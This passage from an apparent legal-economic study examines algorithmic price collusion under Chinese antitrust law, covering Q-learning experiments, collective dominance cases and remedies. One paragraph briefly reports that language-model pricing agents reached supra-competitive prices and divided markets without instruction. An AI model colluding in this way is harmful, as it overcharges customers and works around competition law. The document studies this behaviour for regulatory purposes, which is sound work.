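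Other scholars recommend caution without ruling out intervention. Qi, Cai and Zhang (2021), in *数字平台智能算法的反竞争效应研究*, a study of how platforms' algorithms affect competition, would ban active algorithmic collusion outright but judge passive collusion under a rule of reason, weighing its harms and benefits in each case. They suggest that prices set through algorithmic collusion may be more likely to reflect the real price. This is a weak defence of collusion, because a price can follow changes in demand accurately and still always be too high. Case-by-case assessment is easier to defend, because the same software may both save a seller money and help it avoid competition.

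Li also favours restrained enforcement, with limited disclosure of firms' algorithms and technological supervision by the authorities. *数字经济下算法共谋风险及反垄断法规制进路* (2024) similarly recommends investing in supervisory technology and trained staff, and improving the supporting rules. These measures would be useful under any of the four positions, because an authority that cannot read a pricing program will find it just as hard to prove Fang's artificial settings as Jiao and Song's monitoring and punishment.

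## Whether the extension would work in practice

Even Zhao, who would leave the law as it is, accepts that pricing programs can reach high prices without communicating. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, which have repeatedly produced high prices. Economists disagree about what keeps those prices high, and the answer matters for any legal test based on monitoring and punishment.

### What pricing experiments have found

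In the best-known experiment, which Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, two programs that learned by a method called Q-learning repeatedly set prices at the same moment. According to *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021), the programs chose from a list of prices running from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and stored only a few past prices.

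A Q-learning program keeps a table. For each combination of recent prices, the table holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from every price the program could charge next. After each period the program corrects the entry for the price it has just charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + δ × best entry for the new situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is again the value today of one unit of profit next period. The program usually charges the price with the best entry but sometimes tries a random price, and it does so less often as time passes.

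The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price. Programs that could not see each other's prices, or that put little value on future profit, learned to compete. These results suggested that the threat of retaliation kept prices up.

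In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched learning off and tested the finished strategies. The retaliation deterred only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them, so prices stayed high.

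A pricing program can miss a profitable price cut. Suppose two sellers use such programs to sell an item that costs each of them 5 yuan. Every day, 20 customers buy one each, and each program can charge 10 yuan or 8. Early on, when both charged 8, one program sold 10 items a day and recorded a daily profit of 30 yuan for that price. Now both charge 10 and earn 50. Charging 8 today would win all 20 customers and earn 60, but the program's table still lists 30 for that price, because the program updates a price's entry only when it charges that price. It therefore stays at 10, even if its rival would never retaliate.

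*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to trace high prices to this way of updating the table, and proves that collusion disappears when programs also correct the entries for prices they did not charge. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, likewise reports that Q-learning programs do not collude if they experiment enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and "spurious" when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

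*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that some economists, too, reserve the word "collusion" for prices that several firms jointly sustain through their behaviour. Collective dominance requires a similar definition, because the authority must explain why it treats independent firms as one.

Newer software may reach high prices more easily. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested programs that use neural networks instead of a table. In some runs they learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, and they began raising prices as soon as they could. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who let large language models, the technology behind chatbots, set prices. These agents also reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Institutional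 AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up product markets without exchanging messages.

These experiments mostly pit identical or very similar programs against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. Likewise, in the first section's calculation, a seller with a δ of 0.4 will undercut even if its rival has a δ of 0.95 and notices the cut after one period. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which collusion broke down when programs met opponents they had not trained with, but its own results suggest that sellers with unequal pricing technology can sometimes collude more. Differences between sellers therefore do not reliably protect customers.

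There is less evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* reports that Assad and colleagues found evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Petrol is a favourable case for collusion because there are few sellers nearby and the product is almost identical. Pump prices also cannot show whether the programs had learned to retaliate, had failed to try lower prices or were following a rule someone had written.

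It is unclear how many firms use the software that economists simulate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites studies of companies that do use it, and says self-learning software is increasingly popular among firms that supply pricing tools to small sellers on platforms such as Amazon. Shi's concern is therefore realistic, but an authority would need evidence from the market in question before it could attribute high prices there to software.

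### How rules since 2020 treat independent programs

Chinese rule-makers have mostly approached algorithmic collusion through monopoly agreements, the route that Fang and Guo prefer. The State Council's Anti-monopoly Committee issued the first detailed text, its guidelines for the platform economy (*国务院反垄断委员会关于平台经济领域的反垄断指南*), in February 2021. The guidelines treat coordination through data, algorithms or platform rules as a concerted practice, but exclude price-following and other parallel conduct that firms decide on independently.

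That exclusion probably covers two self-learning programs whose owners have had no contact. It would be odd to treat an owner who did not know about the pattern more harshly than one who chose to follow a rival's price, though an authority might argue that the first owner never decided on the pattern. The AML's 2022 clause on algorithms did not settle the matter, because it added no new prohibition.

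The Supreme People's Court went further in its 2024 interpretation for civil monopoly cases, *最高人民法院关于审理垄断民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的解释*. A claimant can present evidence of parallel conduct together with evidence of either communication or market conditions. If this makes a concerted practice fairly likely, the defendants must give a reasonable explanation for their conduct, even if the claimant cannot show any communication. The interpretation also lets courts apply the ban on agreements between competitors where firms use algorithms to communicate or to align their conduct.

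This removes part, but not all, of the advantage that collective dominance offered when Shi wrote, at least in private lawsuits. The Court accepts a firm's independent response to market changes as a reasonable explanation. The owner of a self-learning program could produce records showing that the program used only public prices and the owner's own sales, and a court might well accept that.

SAMR published compliance guidelines for online platforms, *互联网平台反垄断合规指引* (2026), on 13 February 2026. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) lists algorithmic collusion among the eight high-risk practices the guidelines identify. The guidelines give the example of two competing platforms that collude through algorithms to align their pricing mechanisms and commission rates, and classify this as an agreement between competitors. Their chapter on dominance has no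 test for whether several platforms hold a dominant position together. The guidelines are not binding, but they suggest that SAMR still thinks of algorithmic collusion mainly as a kind of agreement.

### When several firms count as dominant

Chinese authorities already use collective dominance, mainly against suppliers of medicines and their ingredients. In 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handled such pricing cases before SAMR existed, penalised two producers of isoniazid, an ingredient used to treat tuberculosis. Xinhua Silk Road's *China fines domestic medicine companies for monopoly pricing* (2017) reports that the country's "top economic planner", the NDRC, announced the decision.

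Nine firms had the certificate needed to make isoniazid, but only three made it. According to Jiao and Song, the combined share of the two producers in the NDRC's case never fell below 77.14 per cent between 2013 and 2016. The NDRC presumed dominance from this figure and did not examine what connected the two.

The 2018 chlorpheniramine case had a fuller analysis. Chlorpheniramine is an ingredient in cold and allergy medicines, and Hunan Er-Kang and Henan Jiushi were its only Chinese producers. Jiao and Song's footnote attributes the decisions to the NDRC, but Mayer Brown's *China's SAMR Fines Hunan Er-Kang And Henan Jiushi CNY 10 Million* (2019), written about five weeks later, says SAMR issued the decision on 30 December 2018. Mayer Brown is probably right, because SAMR had taken over enforcement by then.

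The two firms held 96.38 per cent of the market in 2017 and 88.55 per cent in the first seven months of 2018, so the presumption applied. SAMR also relied on a strategic cooperation agreement, a possible acquisition of one firm by the other, and their coordinated conduct. It found that drug makers depended on the two suppliers and that strict licensing kept others out.

If the firms' only connection were their software, the authority would lack most of the evidence that made this case stronger than the isoniazid case. Two retailers with self-learning programs would have no cooperation agreement and no planned acquisition. The authority would have only market shares, market conditions and parallel prices to rely on.

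Later medicine cases have involved larger groups. JD Supra's *Abuse of Collective Dominance* reports that SAMR presumed three suppliers of injectable calcium gluconate dominant because they held more than 87 per cent of the market in each year from 2016 to 2018. The article contrasts this with the EU, where such cases are rare and have involved structural or contractual links between the firms. In a 2023 penalty decision (*行政处罚决定书*), Shanghai's market regulator found that four companies, one more than the statutory presumption can cover, had abused dominance by selling the antibiotic polymyxin B at unfairly high prices.

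None of these cases concerned pricing algorithms. Jiao and Song wrote in 2021 that collective dominance cases mainly involved pharmaceutical ingredients, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), in *蛇年回顾*, reports that abuse of dominance cases in China still centred on utilities and pharmaceuticals in 2025. No widely reported collective dominance decision appears to have concerned pricing software.

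Jiao and Song show that the presumption can give conflicting results. Suppose the largest firm in a market has 55 per cent and the next two have 15 per cent each. The largest firm passes the one-firm test on its own. Together with either of the others it has 70 per cent, which passes the two-firm test, and all three have 85 per cent, which passes the three-firm test. The authority could therefore presume that one, two or three firms are dominant at the same time. Jiao and Song object that if the largest firm already controls the market, the other two cannot control it as well.

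Pricing software makes this a practical problem. If the two smaller firms' programs just follow the leader's price, the three firms' conduct looks uniform. An authority that counted all three as dominant could then fine each follower up to a tenth of its annual sales for a price that neither could have set alone.

SAMR's 2023 rules on abuse of dominance, *禁止滥用市场支配地位行为规定*, reduce the risk. Whenever the authority finds two or more firms dominant, it must also consider the extra factors from the interim rules, such as whether the firms act uniformly. The rules set no maximum number of firms, so they could cover the four charger sellers that the presumption misses. However, they still do not rank or weight the factors.

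In a civil case, the Supreme People's Court allows firms to rebut the presumption by showing both that they do not act uniformly and that substantial competition exists between them, or by showing that other firms effectively constrain them as a group. Two retailers whose programs match each other's discounts within minutes may be competing hard, but their conduct is uniform, so they might have to rely on the second defence.

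Price records may not show whether such retailers compete, because the retaliation that Jiao and Song would accept as proof of awareness may not be what keeps prices high. A better test would be to run copies of the programs offline, change one seller's price and measure whether undercutting would have been profitable. An authority could do this only if the firms had kept the relevant versions of their software.

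### Proving that the price is unfair

A finding of dominance would not complete the case. To decide whether a price is unfairly high, SAMR's 2023 rules let the authority compare it with:

- other sellers' prices under similar conditions;
- the same seller's prices in other areas;
- the seller's earlier prices, if costs have been stable;
- the rise in the seller's costs.

These comparisons worked well in the medicine cases because the prices were extreme. Mayer Brown reports that Hunan Er-Kang charged 2,940 yuan a kilogram for chlorpheniramine in July 2018, three to four times the average cost of obtaining it. In the July 2017 decision against Second Pharma and Tianjin Handewei, the authority compared prices with those of the year before and found increases of 3.52 times and 19 times.

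Pricing programs might raise prices much more gradually. Suppose several online sellers each pay 60 yuan for a pair of headphones and would charge 66 if they competed. Over two years their programs move the price up to 80. The authority could not detect the increase by comparing the sellers with one another, because all of them charge 80. If they sell nationwide at one price, it could not compare areas either. Their costs have not changed, but the authority would still have to argue that a rise of only 21 per cent, less than 1 per cent a month, exceeds a normal increase.

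The Court's interpretation is more useful for this example because it adds the seller's rate of return, the gap between the price and cost plus a reasonable competitive profit, and how long the high price has lasted. The sellers earn 20 yuan on each pair, more than three times the 6 yuan they would earn under competition. But someone still has to establish that the competitive price would have been 66. Prices from before the sellers adopted the software could help, if demand and the sellers' services had not changed much since.

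Mayer Brown considers unfair pricing easier to prove in China than in the EU or the UK. It cites a case about the drug company Flynn Pharma, in which a British tribunal said that comparing price with cost was not enough and that the authority should also have considered the price under normal competition. The British approach seems safer for algorithmic pricing, where the markup may be modest, because an authority that only compared price with cost could punish an efficient seller for having low costs.

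Parallel high prices would also not be enough because, in a civil abuse case, the Court requires dominance, the alleged conduct, a restrictive effect on competition and the absence of a justification. The Court lets judges make a preliminary finding of dominance from a price that has stayed clearly above the competitive level for a long time, but only if the market also clearly lacks competition, innovation and new entrants. The price alone therefore cannot prove both dominance and abuse.

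### Who answers, and what an authority could order

SAMR's rules forbid dominant firms from using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to commit an abuse. They don't treat software that has learned its own strategy separately, so the seller remains the natural defendant, even if nobody there understood how the program chose the price. The authority can consider the nature, seriousness and duration of the conduct when it sets the fine, so the seller's ignorance might reduce the penalty.

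Experiments give owners a commercial reason to supervise their programs. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained two programs as Calvano and colleagues had done, then forced one to change its price. The programs seemed to handle price cuts but not price rises, and they were easy to fool. A firm that used them without close supervision would therefore run a significant risk. A large retailer could hardly call it unreasonable to expect checks it needs to protect itself.

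The software supplier may be better placed to prevent the problem, but the present rules apply to suppliers mainly when their clients have a monopoly agreement. Under the Court's interpretation, a business that substantially helps others to make or carry out such an agreement shares liability for the resulting losses, unless it proves that it did not know of the agreement and had no reason to know. Substantial help includes passing on information and helping to carry out punishments.

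If the sellers are ordered to stop charging an unfair price, somebody has to decide what they may charge instead. If SAMR set a maximum of 66 yuan for the headphones, it would have to revise the figure whenever costs or demand changed. The Court's interpretation allows a judge to order positive steps to restore competition when stopping the abuse is not enough. These steps could include changes to the software.

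The experiments suggest that an authority could require programs to try lower prices more often, or to estimate the profit from prices they have not charged. It could also limit their access to rivals' prices or delay their responses, which would make undercutting more profitable. Each change has a drawback. Testing different prices loses sales or margin, and a seller that cannot see or quickly answer a rival's discount will also be slower to match a genuine bargain.

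Retraining programs separately, or pairing them with new opponents, is harder to judge. It might break a pattern that depended on two particular programs learning together. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that their results change what to expect from such remedies, because the programs did not sustain their behavior through credible threats. An authority would do better to test a change on copies of the sellers' software before imposing it, and to compare prices before and after the change.

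SAMR's procedure for commitments would suit this sort of trial. A firm under investigation can offer specific measures, and SAMR can suspend the case while it checks that the firm carries them out. It must reopen the case if the firm fails to do so or the facts change significantly. SAMR can accept commitments only before it has verified the conduct and found it to be an abuse, so the firms would have to offer them early.

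The 2026 compliance guidelines could make such commitments easier to check. They suggest that platforms screen their pricing algorithms for excessive price adjustments, uniform price recommendations and strategic sharing of algorithms. They also encourage platforms to withdraw risky algorithms quickly and keep complete audit records. If those records included old versions of the software and the prices it had tried, an investigator could find out whether a program had ever tested a lower price and, if so, what happened.
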